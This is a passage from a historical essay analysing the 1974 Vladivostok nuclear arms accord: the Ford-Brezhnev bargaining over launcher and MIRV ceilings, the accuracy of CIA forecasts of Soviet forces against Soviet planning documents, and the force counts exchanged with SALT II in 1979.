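The last option was a clever answer to Jackson. It would have given both countries the same legal rights, and Kissinger expected each to choose the package that matched its own plans. He thought the Soviets would almost certainly reject the limits on throw-weight. To reach equal totals of 2,000, the United States would have had to give up 54 Titan missiles and 250 older bombers. Kissinger said Washington was planning to phase these out anyway, according to the minutes of the meeting (National Security Council, 1974).

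Kissinger preferred offsetting advantages. He wrote that without an agreement the United States would certainly choose a smaller number of better weapons, so rejecting a lower American total meant rejecting in an agreement "what we would inevitably do without an agreement". This is a good argument about the planned force, but it does not fully address Schlesinger's point, because a government that changes its mind about how many launchers to build still cannot exceed a treaty limit without breaking or leaving the treaty.

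### From 2,200 to 2,400

Washington sent Moscow a proposal for equal limits on 19 October, and Kissinger explained it to Brezhnev in the Kremlin six days later. The notes of that session, filed with Brent Scowcroft's *Memorandum for the President* (1974), record its terms. Each side could have up to 2,500 launchers while it brought in new weapons, but would have to cut to 2,350 by October 1982 and to 2,200 by the end of 1983 or soon after. Each could have 1,300 MIRVed missiles. The United States could deploy no more than 250 B-1s. The Soviet Union could deploy no more than 250 of its largest missiles and could not put MIRVs on them. Neither could deploy more than 175 missiles or bombers in any year.

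Brezhnev answered with 2,000 launchers for the United States and 2,400 for the Soviet Union, close to what Kissinger had told Ford each side planned to have.

The next evening Brezhnev recited a fuller offer from memory. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974), the Soviet Union would carry out its programme up to a limit of 2,400 and the United States its "program or plans de facto" of 2,200. By the end of 1985 both would have the right to 2,400, though Brezhnev also wanted to subtract British missiles from the American share. Each side could have 1,320 MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev justified the 2,400 limit by saying that, unless the limits were set this way, the Soviet Union would have to scrap some of its land-based missiles.

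Kissinger was pleased with the offer but did not want the Pentagon to see it yet. He told Ford that the Pentagon would tear it apart and that the details would leak to Jackson. On 13 November he gave the Soviet ambassador a counter-proposal in which the United States accepted 2,400 as the eventual ceiling but asked for the right to reach it from 1984.

| Date (1974) | Proposed by | American launchers | Soviet launchers | Combined | MIRVed missiles |
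|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October | United States | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 1,300 each |
| 25 October | Soviet Union | 2,000 | 2,400 | 4,400 | – |
| 26 October | Soviet Union | 2,200, then 2,400 by the end of 1985 | 2,400 | 4,600, then 4,800 | 1,320 each |
| 13 November | United States | 2,200, then 2,400 from 1984 | 2,400 | 4,600, then 4,800 | an American lead, then 1,320 each |
| 23 November | Soviet Union | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 1,320 each |

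The table leaves out the temporary higher limits in the first American proposal and the British deduction in the second Soviet one.

Accepting 2,400 changed what Washington wanted from the other limits. Brezhnev had suggested that each side build no more than ten new missile submarines, which would give the United States 240 Trident missiles, the number it had planned. A briefing paper for Ford, sent to Kissinger with the *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)*, advised asking for twelve submarines and 288 missiles instead, "to permit us to reach the 2400 aggregate in 1984/1985". It also suggested extending production of the Trident and the B-1. Ford's advisers were now fitting possible programmes to the ceiling, the reverse of their approach in September.

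### The last 200 launchers

When Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on the evening of 23 November, they spent much of their time discussing 200 American launchers of little military value. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening, Ford said he needed them to satisfy Congress and his own experts. Brezhnev was willing to write 2,400 into the agreement for both sides if Ford would promise in a separate letter not to build the last 200 before the end of 1985. Kissinger said such a letter would be very dangerous at home, especially if Congress did not know about it, and might not bind the next president.

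Brezhnev then asked about a lasting trade in which the Soviet Union would have more launchers and the United States more MIRVed missiles. Kissinger replied that he would personally prefer this on strategic grounds and had suggested it to Ford. He said the last 200 American weapons "would not be very good systems" and might be of some use against China but not against the Soviet Union. Six weeks earlier, Ford had been ready to defend an unequal agreement in Congress. He now agreed with Kissinger on the substance, but told Brezhnev that such an agreement could help elect an administration less committed to good relations with Moscow.

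Brezhnev asked how the United States could reach 2,400 without digging new silos. Kissinger said the Americans had needed to work this out themselves. Under their plan for a lower limit until 1984, each new Trident missile or B-1 might require them to retire an old weapon. They would therefore delay the new weapons slightly, then add more after 1983 while keeping some B-52s and Polaris submarines.

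An American force of 1,000 Minuteman, 496 Poseidon and 288 Trident missiles and 250 B-1 bombers would total 2,034, which is 366 short of the 2,400 ceiling. In October Kissinger had counted 160 Polaris missiles and 250 B-52s, excluding the oldest bombers. To reach the ceiling, the United States would have had to keep about nine-tenths of these ageing weapons or buy many more new ones. It had no obligation to do either, since 2,400 was a maximum, but an administration that had fought for the number could expect pressure to use it.

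During this discussion Brezhnev left the room. The American notes do not record whom he consulted. When he returned, he proposed 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, which either could reach at any time after 1977, with no letter and no intermediate stage. Ford had come prepared to accept 2,200 launchers until 1984, so the final terms were looser for the United States than those it had brought. In return, Ford gave up the temporary American lead in MIRVed missiles.

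### Rights that neither side expected to use

Kissinger asked that evening what would happen to the narrower limits the two sides had discussed: 250 B-1s, 288 Trident missiles and 180 heavy Soviet missiles with MIRVs. The limits on American weapons would hardly have affected Washington's plans, which called for 240 B-1s and 240 Trident missiles. Gromyko prompted Brezhnev to insist that each side be free to choose its own mix of forces, and the two sides dropped these limits.

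The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 November records a similar exchange the next morning. Ford offered to ban bombers from carrying missiles with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 of its heavy missiles. Dobrynin told his colleagues that the Soviet Union would not want more than 200 anyway. Brezhnev and Gromyko thought he might be right but wanted to keep the option. After a break of almost an hour, the two sides agreed to drop both limits.

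Kissinger offered to bet any amount that the Soviet Union would never put MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles and that the United States would never build the long-range missiles. "But it seems that weapons designers have won," he added. He would have lost at least half of the bet, because the Soviet Union eventually put MIRVs on more than 300 heavy missiles. This supports Schlesinger's concern with legal rights. A limit that seems to restrict nothing when it is signed may matter several years later, and a country may end up using a right that it had no intention of using.

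The leaders settled on one new restriction that could have affected American forces. Each missile on a bomber with a range over 600 kilometres would count toward the 2,400 ceiling, so a bomber carrying 15 such missiles would use up 15 places. Ford said some of his advisers strongly objected. He had offered to count ballistic missiles, while Brezhnev's summary referred simply to missiles, and the two governments later disagreed about whether cruise missiles counted too.

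### How 1,320 matched the American programme

In his October paper, Kissinger assumed that the United States would have 550 MIRVed ICBMs, the number of Minuteman IIIs in Moorer's forecast. With 496 Poseidon missiles, that made 1,046. Ten Trident submarines with 24 tubes each would add 240, for a total of 1,286. The limit in the same paper was 1,300, and the final limit was 1,320, 34 more than the programme required.

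With twelve Tridents, the total would have been 1,334, which is 14 over the limit. The navy could have met the limit by retiring one Poseidon submarine with its 16 missiles.

Sonnenfeldt told Ford in a briefing paper that the limit of 1,320 "incorporates our plans for the Trident, Poseidon and Minuteman". He also wrote that the original American proposal, a ceiling of 2,200 launchers, would have "virtually no effect on our weapons programs" in the near term. The higher ceiling of 2,400 could only have had less effect.

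The earlier American offers also tracked planned forces. In the summer of 1974, Nixon proposed a limit of 1,100 MIRVed missiles that would last only until 1979. The Minuteman IIIs and Poseidons, together with the missiles on the first two Trident submarines, would have come to 1,094. When the two sides discussed a limit lasting until 1985, Washington raised its figure by 200, about the number of missiles the other eight Trident submarines would carry. It would have had no obvious reason to raise the limit in step with the submarine schedule if it had started from a judgement about how many MIRVed missiles were safe.

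The papers do not show why 1,300 became 1,320. Kissinger offered 1,300 on the morning of 25 October and Brezhnev used 1,320 the next evening, although the briefing paper describes 1,320 as an American proposal. The higher figure is exactly 60 per cent of 2,200, which may be a coincidence.

Some evidence suggests that the ceilings were lower than what the United States might otherwise have built. At Vladivostok Kissinger told Brezhnev that the American proposals would cap the MIRV, B-1 and Trident programmes, and that no law required the United States to stop adding MIRVs in 1977. It had another 450 Minuteman missiles that it could convert. With those and ten Tridents it would have had 1,736 MIRVed missiles, 416 more than the agreement allowed. Kissinger had warned Brezhnev in October that, without an agreement, the United States would build much larger missiles and probably more of them.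 Ford said he had put off decisions on the defence budget until he knew how the talks would end.

Kissinger was trying to persuade a rival that the United States was giving something up, so what he and his colleagues told Ford in private deserves more weight. On 7 October Brown said that the United States already had more MIRV capacity than it needed and was not fully loading its Poseidon missiles. Schlesinger expected to put MIRVs on about two-thirds of the force by the early 1980s and saw little value in going further. Ford doubted that Congress would increase the defence budget without a crisis, and after the Kremlin session on the morning of 25 October, Kissinger reported that the Soviet leaders might be counting on this. The ceiling may have prevented a larger American build-up in response to some later shock, but Washington was not planning one.

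The 1,320 ceiling probably restrained the Soviet Union more than the United States. According to the briefing paper, it was below what Moscow could deploy and would force a choice. The Soviet Union could either have 800 to 900 MIRVed missiles on land and 400 to 500 on submarines, or put them all on land.

### What Moscow gave up

Since the start of SALT, the Soviet Union had asked for compensation for American "forward-based systems", the aircraft and other nuclear weapons that the United States kept within reach of Soviet territory. It also wanted credit for British and French weapons. Schlesinger replied that the Soviet Union had plenty of shorter-range weapons of its own, including 600 medium- and intermediate-range missiles. Kissinger saw a difference, because the American weapons could strike the Soviet Union while most of the Soviet ones could not reach the United States.

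U. Alexis Johnson, Smith's successor as chief negotiator, told the National Security Council on 18 October that the Soviet delegation in Geneva talked about forward-based systems more than anything else. The delegation had once hoped that the United States would withdraw them all, but now seemed ready to accept an agreement in principle to withdraw them. Without any withdrawal, it claimed a right to additional forces. It had also begun to cite China as a reason for needing more forces. The 200-launcher lead in Brezhnev's offer of 26 October was partly compensation of this kind.

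At Vladivostok, Brezhnev gave up the lead and left the forward-based systems out of the agreement. Ford had offered to stop using Rota, a naval base in Spain, for submarines with nuclear weapons after 1983, and he promised to confirm this in a letter. He said he made the offer most reluctantly. In October, Kissinger had suggested a similar gesture on forward-based systems, which was to give up the base at Holy Loch in Scotland that he said the United States did not need.

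Gromyko called the loss of the 200-launcher lead "an enormous concession". According to a later briefing for Ford in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Brezhnev also believed he had moved further than the Americans by accepting equal totals without counting forward-based systems. In principle this was true, because Moscow had argued for compensation for five years. But the Soviet Union gave up little in practice. It kept its own 2,400, and Kissinger had just explained that the United States would fill its additional places with old bombers and submarines.

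Brezhnev's reasons are known only from what he said to Americans and from what American intelligence believed. He wanted to avoid scrapping land-based missiles and did not want his first meeting with Ford to begin with a dispute. He also talked of saving billions of roubles for domestic needs. In September William Colby, the director of central intelligence, had told the council that Soviet leaders saw no promising alternative to détente, the policy of better relations with the United States. He said they still felt behind in technology, especially MIRVs, tended to build more than they needed, and depended heavily on their military for information about the balance of forces. These accounts fit an offer that would protect the existing Soviet force and allow it to catch up in MIRVs.

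On 26 October, a month before critics made the same point, Brezhnev complained to Kissinger that people would see the two countries replacing an old agreement with "a new agreement with higher ceilings" and conclude that they had ignored their obligations. He had a motive for belittling the talks on numbers, since he was then promoting a more ambitious pledge of joint action against any nuclear attacker, but his was a fair description of the American launcher limit.

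### Whether a lower equal ceiling was possible

Ford's advisers did not believe Moscow would come down to the American plan. On 7 October Schlesinger thought it would probably refuse 2,000 but might accept 2,300 or 2,400. Kissinger thought 2,200 to 2,300 was achievable, perhaps with gestures on forward-based systems, but expected that getting much lower would take a confrontation. He thought the two sides could agree on 2,500 within a year, but he would then have to defend an agreement that led the United States to increase its forces.

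By these estimates, 2,400 was near the lowest equal ceiling available, though perhaps not the lowest. Washington asked for 2,200 in October and Brezhnev refused. The history of the offers in Sonnenfeldt's briefing paper lists no later American attempt at an equal 2,300. It goes directly from Brezhnev's 2,400 to how soon the United States could have the same number. Brezhnev said that a lower limit would mean scrapping missiles, but he was bargaining, and he might have accepted another 100 cuts in return for a larger concession than Rota.

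An equal ceiling of 2,300 would have been 300 above the planned American force. Only a ceiling below 2,000 would have constrained the United States, and nobody at the council meetings expected Moscow to accept one without a large American build-up first. Unequal limits could also have held down the combined total. Brezhnev's first reply would have allowed the two countries 4,400 launchers between them, the same total as the American proposal for 2,200 each. The terms Ford brought home allowed 4,800, which raised the American limit in Brezhnev's reply by 400 and left the Soviet limit unchanged.

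## Intelligence estimates: what might have been built without the ceilings

Ford's advisers knew that a ceiling of 2,400 launchers was well above the American plan. They defended it on the grounds that American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to exceed both Vladivostok limits if nothing stopped it. If the forecasts were right, the agreement prevented hundreds of launchers and even more MIRVed missiles. The CIA's later reviews of its own work and Soviet papers that became available after the Cold War make it possible to test the forecasts.

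### The forecasts behind the defence

Ford met his National Security Council on 2 December 1974, eight days after leaving Vladivostok. In his talking points for the meeting, Kissinger (1974, *National Security Council Meeting*) complained that critics were comparing the agreement with an ideal one, when the real alternative was no agreement. He put the most likely Soviet force without an agreement at 2,600 launchers, including 1,950 MIRVed missiles, and the maximum at 3,300 launchers, including 3,100 MIRVed missiles. He gave no year for these forces, but presumably meant 1985, when the agreement would end.

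Ford told the council that he would have liked a ceiling of 1,700 or 2,000. He was reassured that the low, middle and high intelligence estimates were all above 2,400, and Colby said the same was true of MIRVs. Ford thought the public would support the agreement if it knew this, and asked how much he could safely release. Colby answered that many of the projections were "judgmental and might be open to attack". Schlesinger suggested saying only that everyone recognised the Soviet Union could go beyond 2,400.

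Kissinger spoke at a press conference five days later. The White House turned his remarks into a short paper for editorial writers and members of Congress, *The Vladivostok Agreement* (Kissinger, 1974). He said the Soviet Union would have to reduce its forces by about 5 per cent. He forecast that in 1985, with the agreement, the United States would have about 11,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 8,000 or 9,000. Without it, the Soviet Union could have anywhere from 11,000 to 20,000. By these figures, the agreement would prevent at least 2,000 Soviet warheads and perhaps as many as 12,000.

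### Submarines under the 1972 freeze

The White House had made a similar argument for SALT I. Its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* projected that, without an agreement, the Soviet Union would have 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The Interim Agreement allowed 62 submarines, so by that projection it would prevent 18 to 23.

Officials seem to have started with the roughly 41 submarines they thought the Soviet Union had built or begun, then added five years of production at eight or nine a year. Their missile figure was cautious. Eighty submarines with 16 tubes each, the standard number on the Y-class, would carry 1,280 missiles, 330 more than the limit of 950. The newer D-class had only 12 tubes, so a mixed fleet would have carried fewer.

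The submarine figure was less cautious, because it included boats that would still be under construction. In October 1972 the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* put 27 Y-class submarines in service, with four more nearly ready. Adding eight or nine a year would bring the fleet in service to between 67 and 72 by October 1977, five to ten more than the limit. The limit would therefore still have reduced the fleet, but by much less than 18 to 23 boats. Moorer told the Senate in March 1973, in testimony that Seik reprinted, that the Soviet Union could reach 62 submarines and 950 missiles before the agreement expired. If its shipyards kept up their pace until they reached those numbers, they would then have had to slow down or stop.

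The case for the ICBM freeze was weaker. In the same estimate, the CIA concluded that the large deployment programmes of the 1960s had "now run their course" and that Moscow was turning to better missiles and silos. The freeze ruled out another wave of new silos, but there was little sign of one coming. In September 1974, according to the Office of the Historian's minutes, Kissinger told Ford it was open to argument whether SALT I had stopped the Soviet programme or just frozen an existing one.

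### Headroom under the Vladivostok ceilings

The table below compares the two Vladivostok ceilings with several possible forces. The count of existing Soviet launchers is the CIA's for October 1972: 1,527 ICBM launchers, 516 SLBM launchers, and 195 heavy bombers and tankers. The next row adds 170 heavy bombers, General Brown's count in December 1974, to the 2,358 missile launchers that the Soviet Union had built or begun by May 1972. The number of Soviet MIRVed missiles in 1974 comes from *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which draws on Soviet documents. Moorer's figure for American MIRVed missiles in 1972 includes some still under conversion.

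| Force | Launchers | Headroom under 2,400 | MIRVed missiles | Headroom under 1,320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, in being | 2,238 (1972) | +162 | 10 (1974) | +1,310 |
| Soviet, built or begun | 2,528 | −128 | – | – |
| Soviet, most likely projection | 2,600 | −200 | 1,950 | −630 |
| Soviet, maximum projection | 3,300 | −900 | 3,100 | −1,780 |
| American, in being | about 2,160 (1974) | +240 | 550 (1972) | +770 |
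| American, planned | about 2,000 | +400 | 1,286 | +34 |
| American, upper options | 2,600 | −200 | 1,736 | −416 |

By the comparison Ford's advisers used, the ceilings constrained only the Soviet Union. The United States could carry out its whole plan and still have room for 400 more launchers. The Soviet Union would have to forgo 200 launchers and 630 MIRVed missiles that it would probably have built.

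Kissinger did not explain his 5 per cent figure, but it matches the second row, since 128 is 5 per cent of 2,528. So he was measuring the cut from weapons that already existed or were under construction, which makes this claim the most solid of his claims as well as the smallest. Moscow could have made the cut easily by scrapping its 209 old SS-7 and SS-8 missiles and replacing only 81 of them.

The last row uses the same generous assumptions for the United States as for the Soviet Union. The ceilings were below both Schlesinger's 2,600 launchers and the 1,736 MIRVed missiles possible if every Minuteman was converted, so by this measure they required American cuts too. Comparing what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build makes an agreement look more one-sided than it was.

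The results also depend on whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, is counted. In September Colby had left it out of his projections, though he said it could add as many as 250 launchers by 1985. According to the 1972 estimate, every American intelligence agency except the Air Force's thought the Backfire was best suited to targets in Europe and Asia.

### How analysts made the projections

American intelligence did not have the Soviet plan. By photographing silos and shipyards and following missile tests, analysts could tell what the Soviet Union would deploy over the next two years or so, but beyond that they were mostly guessing. "We have never had solid evidence on these matters," they wrote of future weapons programmes in the 1972 CIA estimate. They drew up five illustrative forces instead of a single forecast.

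In September 1974, Colby showed Ford two projections. In one, the Interim Agreement lapsed in 1977 and the Soviet Union pursued every attractive option, succeeded in pushing its technology to the limit, and built at close to its highest past rates. In the other, which was his best estimate, the Soviet Union kept to the Interim Agreement's launcher limits indefinitely and worked more slowly. The difference between the projections does not measure the effect of an agreement, because Colby changed the level of Soviet effort as well as the legal limit.

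By December the council also had an estimate of the most likely Soviet force without an agreement, the 2,600 launchers with 1,950 MIRVed missiles. The physical evidence supported fewer MIRVed missiles. Colby had reported signs that the Soviet Union would convert 601 SS-11 silos for new missiles, and perhaps all of the roughly 300 SS-9 silos as well. That would make about 900 missiles on land, and with some on submarines he saw a potential for about 1,000 MIRVed missiles by around 1980, close to the number Brezhnev had proposed in March. Kissinger called 1,000 the Soviet "minimum program", but it was also the number supported by American satellite evidence of silos. It was 320 below the ceiling on MIRVed missiles. Reaching 1,950 would have required another 950 missiles in the first half of the 1980s, and nobody in Washington could yet see any preparations for those.

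The maximum projection is harder to believe. A force of 3,300 launchers with 3,100 MIRVed missiles leaves only 200 launchers for bombers and missiles without MIRVs. The Soviet Union already had 170 heavy bombers, so nearly all of its missiles, on land and at sea, would have needed MIRVs. But Colby had told Ford in September that Moscow seemed to be modernizing 420 other SS-11 silos for a missile without MIRVs.

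The maximum projection required a high but not impossible rate of production. Starting from ten MIRVed missiles in 1974, the Soviet Union would have had to add about 280 a year until the end of 1985. Carl Duckett of the CIA told Ford that the Soviet Union had dug 265 silos a year for the SS-9 and SS-11 at its peak, and its shipyards could add roughly 130 submarine tubes a year. Soviet industry would have had to work at about 70 per cent of that combined peak for eleven years.

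### How the forecasts compared with events

The CIA reviewed its past estimates of Soviet forces in 1976 and 1989, and later published the main findings of both reviews in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a collection of declassified documents. The 1989 review found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones. Analysts made this mistake in their low projections as well as their high ones. In 1975 they predicted that Moscow would replace more than 90 per cent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent.

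This error matters for the MIRV ceiling because the Soviet Union had almost no MIRVed missiles in 1974, so nearly every one in the forecast had to be new. If analysts overstated the most likely force in the same proportion, the forecast of 1,950 MIRVed missiles falls to about 1,300, just under the ceiling. This crude calculation suggests that a forecasting error ordinary for the period could explain the entire apparent Soviet cut.

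The reviewers attributed part of the problem to analysts' use of the late-1960s Soviet missile build-up as a guide to future deployment. The Soviet Union never came near that pace again. Analysts may also have been wary of repeating their mistake of the 1960s, when, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s.

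Analysts also often expected weapons to enter service too early. Of 17 weapons they predicted for after 1970, ten arrived later than expected, six on time and one early. The 1989 review gave three reasons for the early dates: analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military needed, some programmes had serious and expensive technical problems, and Moscow had slowed others to stay within arms control limits. The last reason helps the defenders of SALT, because it means that the agreements account for some of the weapons missing from the Soviet force.

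Some estimates were too low. Analysts expected Soviet submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they eventually did. The 1976 review also found that nobody had foreseen how much larger the Soviet Union could make its missiles without widening their silos. The mid-1970s forecasts of total warheads were about right because they predicted too many new missiles and too few warheads on each submarine missile, and the two errors cancelled out.

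Forecasts of Soviet launcher numbers under SALT were accurate throughout the 1970s. From 1971 analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would stay within the SALT limit on launchers and used the limit to set their projections, and the Soviet Union did stay within it. The accuracy of the forecasts is weak evidence that the limit restrained the Soviet Union, because it may have planned to stop at that level anyway.

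### What Moscow planned

Soviet documents can help separate these possibilities. Podvig worked mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who from 1974 to 1990 advised the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defence industry. The basic plan for the ICBM force came out of a dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s so bitter that participants called it the "small civil war". The dispute was over whether to keep a large force of vulnerable missiles, useful mainly if the Soviet Union fired first, or to build missiles that could survive an attack. The leadership chose MIRVed missiles in stronger silos.

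Under this plan the Soviet Union would have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and stay at that level for the rest of the decade. Officials changed the mix of missiles several times but kept the total. The table compares the plan with American projections, all of which Podvig reports.

| | Soviet ICBM warheads |
|---|---|
| Soviet plan for the 1980s | 6,200–6,500 |
| American projections made in 1974 | about 7,000–14,000 |
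| American projections made in 1975–79 | 6,500–9,000 |
| American projection made in 1981–82, for 1988 | about 10,000 |

The low projection of 1974 was only about 10 per cent above the Soviet plan, which the American analysts had never seen. The high one was more than twice the plan. The analysts expected the Soviet force to keep growing, but Soviet planners intended it to level off.

The Soviet ICBM plan also fits Kissinger's forecast with an agreement better than his forecast without one. If the Soviet Union had 8,000 or 9,000 warheads, with 6,200 to 6,500 on ICBMs, the other 1,500 to 2,800 would be on submarines and bombers. With the same ICBM plan, it would have needed at least 4,500 warheads on submarines and bombers to reach a total of 11,000, and at least 13,500 to reach 20,000.

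The plan is harder to compare with the limit of 1,320, because the limit counted missiles, not warheads. The three new Soviet ICBMs initially carried four, six and eight warheads. At an average of six, the planned warheads would need at most about 1,080 missiles. To reach a total of 1,950 MIRVed missiles, the Soviet Union would have needed about 870 more on submarines, nearly every submarine launcher that the 1972 agreement allowed. A plan for 300 or 400 on submarines would have put the total close to 1,320. This estimate is rough, because the average depends on how many missiles of each type Moscow wanted, but it makes a small Soviet sacrifice more plausible than one of 630 missiles.

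Kissinger told the council in December that the Soviet Union planned at least 200 mobile ICBMs, which would now have to fit under its ceiling. The Kataev papers confirm this, showing plans for about 260 single-warhead Temp-2S mobile missiles by 1985, and about 300 in a 1977 version of the plan. The Interim Agreement would not have stopped the Soviet Union from adding them to its existing force, but under the Vladivostok terms it would have had to remove another launcher for each one. It agreed to give up the missile during the SALT II negotiations. Podvig notes that the Soviet side was dissatisfied with the missile, and it had already begun work on a better one in 1977, so it probably lost little by giving up the Temp-2S.

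Podvig found one case in which arms control may have prevented a much larger increase in warheads. Before SALT II, Soviet designers considered putting as many as 38 warheads on a new version of their heavy missile, whose existing version carried ten, and 18 on another missile that carried six. SALT II banned increases in the number of warheads on existing missiles. Podvig suspects that the designers may have dropped the idea anyway because such missiles were impractical. The Vladivostok ceilings would not have prevented them, because a missile with 38 warheads counted once toward the limit of 1,320, the same as a missile with four.

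### Whether the plan shows what Moscow would have built

Podvig concludes that internal limits, not necessarily arms control, determined the size of the Soviet ICBM programme. The leadership approved three MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy competing design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting silos. That cost then seems to have been the main limit on how many missiles the Soviet Union deployed.

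In September 1974 Kissinger had given Ford a different explanation for the silo conversions. He said that digging a new silo was cheaper than rebuilding an old one, so if the Soviet Union was rebuilding old ones, the 1972 ban on new silos must have held its numbers down significantly. Ikle replied at once that the two cost about the same. The timing also weakens Kissinger's argument. Soviet designers began work on the new heavy missile in 1969 and on one of the two smaller ones in 1970, and both used modified versions of existing silos. The designers had therefore chosen to reuse old silos before the ban, though they may have expected one, since the SALT talks had begun by late 1969.

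This difficulty applies to the whole plan. Soviet leaders settled the plan while they were negotiating limits on launchers, and they may have asked for less than they would have without SALT. The documents are much better evidence than an American guess, but they show what Moscow intended to build with some kind of agreement in prospect, not what it would have built with none.

The Soviet economy could probably have supported a larger force in the 1970s. A CIA survey of 1965 to 1980 found that annual military spending had nearly doubled in real terms and that weapons factories had expanded by nearly 60 per cent. The economy was under more strain by 1979 and 1980, when a force of 3,300 launchers would have needed its heaviest spending. It was growing by little more than 1 per cent a year, and military spending already took more than one-eighth of national output. Kissinger told the council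 that for Brezhnev "every weapon comes out of somebody's pocket".

It is also uncertain how far Moscow would have reacted to the United States. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* criticises the American estimates for treating Soviet intentions as fixed, when American weapons and policies could have changed them. If the talks had failed and Washington had carried out its threat to build more, Soviet leaders might have dropped their plan for a larger one. That is the best remaining argument that the ceilings prevented a great deal. But Podvig attributes the Soviet build-up mainly to the inertia of the defence industry, and the CIA's reviewers thought in 1976 that Moscow had pursued its goals without much concern for the American response. If inertia drove the programme, failed talks would not have doubled it, at least not quickly.

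The Kataev evidence covers ICBMs far better than submarines. But the 1972 limit was most likely to constrain submarines, because the shipyards were still building them when the two governments agreed on it. A Soviet naval building plan from about 1971 would do more to settle the argument over SALT I than any further American estimate.

### Who gained from a high forecast

Almost everyone in the Washington debate could use a high forecast of Soviet forces. For Ford and Kissinger, it made a ceiling of 2,400 look like a substantial cut. Schlesinger was trying to get a defence budget through Congress, and asked Kissinger not to argue in public that both sides already had more weapons than they needed. Opponents of détente used high forecasts to argue that SALT was failing and that the United States had to rearm. The main exceptions were critics who thought the ceilings were too high, since a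 low forecast would have helped them argue that the 2,400 ceiling prevented very little.

The error seems to have come from a faulty method rather than from anyone inventing numbers to help the White House. Analysts kept making it until 1986, long after Ford had left office, even in projections that assumed little Soviet effort. Colby also told Ford plainly that the projections were open to challenge. Kissinger's use of them is easier to criticise, because he told the public that the Soviet Union might build 20,000 warheads and left out the warning Colby had given five days before.

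### A smaller worst case

Kissinger also argued that a ceiling would let each government plan against a known maximum, instead of preparing for the largest force the other might build. This argument does not depend on the forecasts being right. Even a limit above both sides' plans could restrain an arms race by reducing the size of the force that each side feared it might face.

The evidence for this is fairly good. Both CIA reviews credit SALT with reducing uncertainty about the number of Soviet launchers. The Soviet side had the same problem. Colby told Ford that its officers tended to give their leaders worst-case accounts of American strength. After Vladivostok, an American planner who trusted the agreement could prepare for 2,400 Soviet launchers instead of 3,300. If Moscow never meant to build the other 900, the ceiling didn't reduce Soviet forces, but it removed a fear that might have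 led Washington to buy weapons.

The benefit was limited to what the ceilings covered, which did not include missile accuracy, and American estimates of Soviet accuracy became the new source of alarm. In the late 1970s American analysts thought that the latest Soviet ICBMs would land within about 220 to 280 metres of their targets half the time, while in Soviet tests the distance was 350 to 400 metres. The difference was enough to make the Minuteman force look almost defenceless. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet ability to destroy American silos did not reach the level American intelligence had credited it with until ten years later, in 1991, and then only barely.

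## Force counts: what was built under the ceilings

In 1985 the Soviet Union had about as many launchers as in 1975 and three times as many warheads. The United States had slightly fewer launchers than in 1970 and more than twice as many warheads. Judging partly by year-by-year counts, the limit on Soviet submarines seems to have restrained forces more than any other SALT limit agreed in 1972 or 1974.

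### The figures exchanged in 1979

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The two governments also signed an agreed count of their forces as of 1 November 1978. The table compares that count with the Vladivostok ceilings.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
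| **Total launchers** | **2,284** | **2,504** |
| Headroom under 2,400 | +116 | −104 |
| **MIRVed missiles** | **1,046** | **704** |
| Headroom under 1,320 | +274 | +616 |

The ceiling of 2,400 left the United States room for 116 more launchers and required the Soviet Union to remove 104, about 4 per cent of its force. FAS (1979) similarly put the Soviet cut at perhaps a hundred older missiles. The Soviet Union never made the cut because SALT II never came into force.

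The American total is misleading because many of the 574 bombers could not fly missions. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, which Norris and Cochran compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists only 376 American bombers at the end of 1978. It leaves out several hundred B-52s that SALT counted but that the Air Force kept in storage in Arizona. It also includes FB-111As, medium bombers that SALT did not count. The Air Force had bought 76 of those, according to the updated edition, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997).

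So between 300 and 376 of the 574 bombers were in operational units. The other 198 to 274 were mostly in storage, though some were probably in training or maintenance. Excluding them lowers the American total to between 2,010 and 2,086 and raises the headroom from 116 to between 314 and 390. This reduced total is close to the force of about 2,000 that Kissinger had described to Ford in 1974 as the American plan, although Carter had since cancelled the B-1 and the Air Force was still flying B-52s.

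Counting the stored aircraft can also make it look as if the United States expanded its bomber force after SALT I. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* puts the American long-range bomber force at about 400 in 1972, including FB-111As. That figure differs from 574 because the two counts include different aircraft.

Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, defended counting the stored B-52s. In a 1979 press report, *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, he said leaving them out would have let the Soviet Union stockpile bombers outside the limit. The rule was sensible, but it made the two forces look more equal than they were. The Soviet lead in launchers was 220 with the stored aircraft counted and more than 400 without them.

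The Soviet total later included some useless launchers too. Podvig's tabulation of the Kataev papers shows 100 old SS-11 missiles in their silos without warheads from 1980 to 1984. In the 1985 figures, those missiles are gone, 99 new mobile missiles appear, and the total number of ICBMs has changed by one. Moscow seems to have kept the old launchers mainly for the right to replace them.

### The unused room for MIRVs

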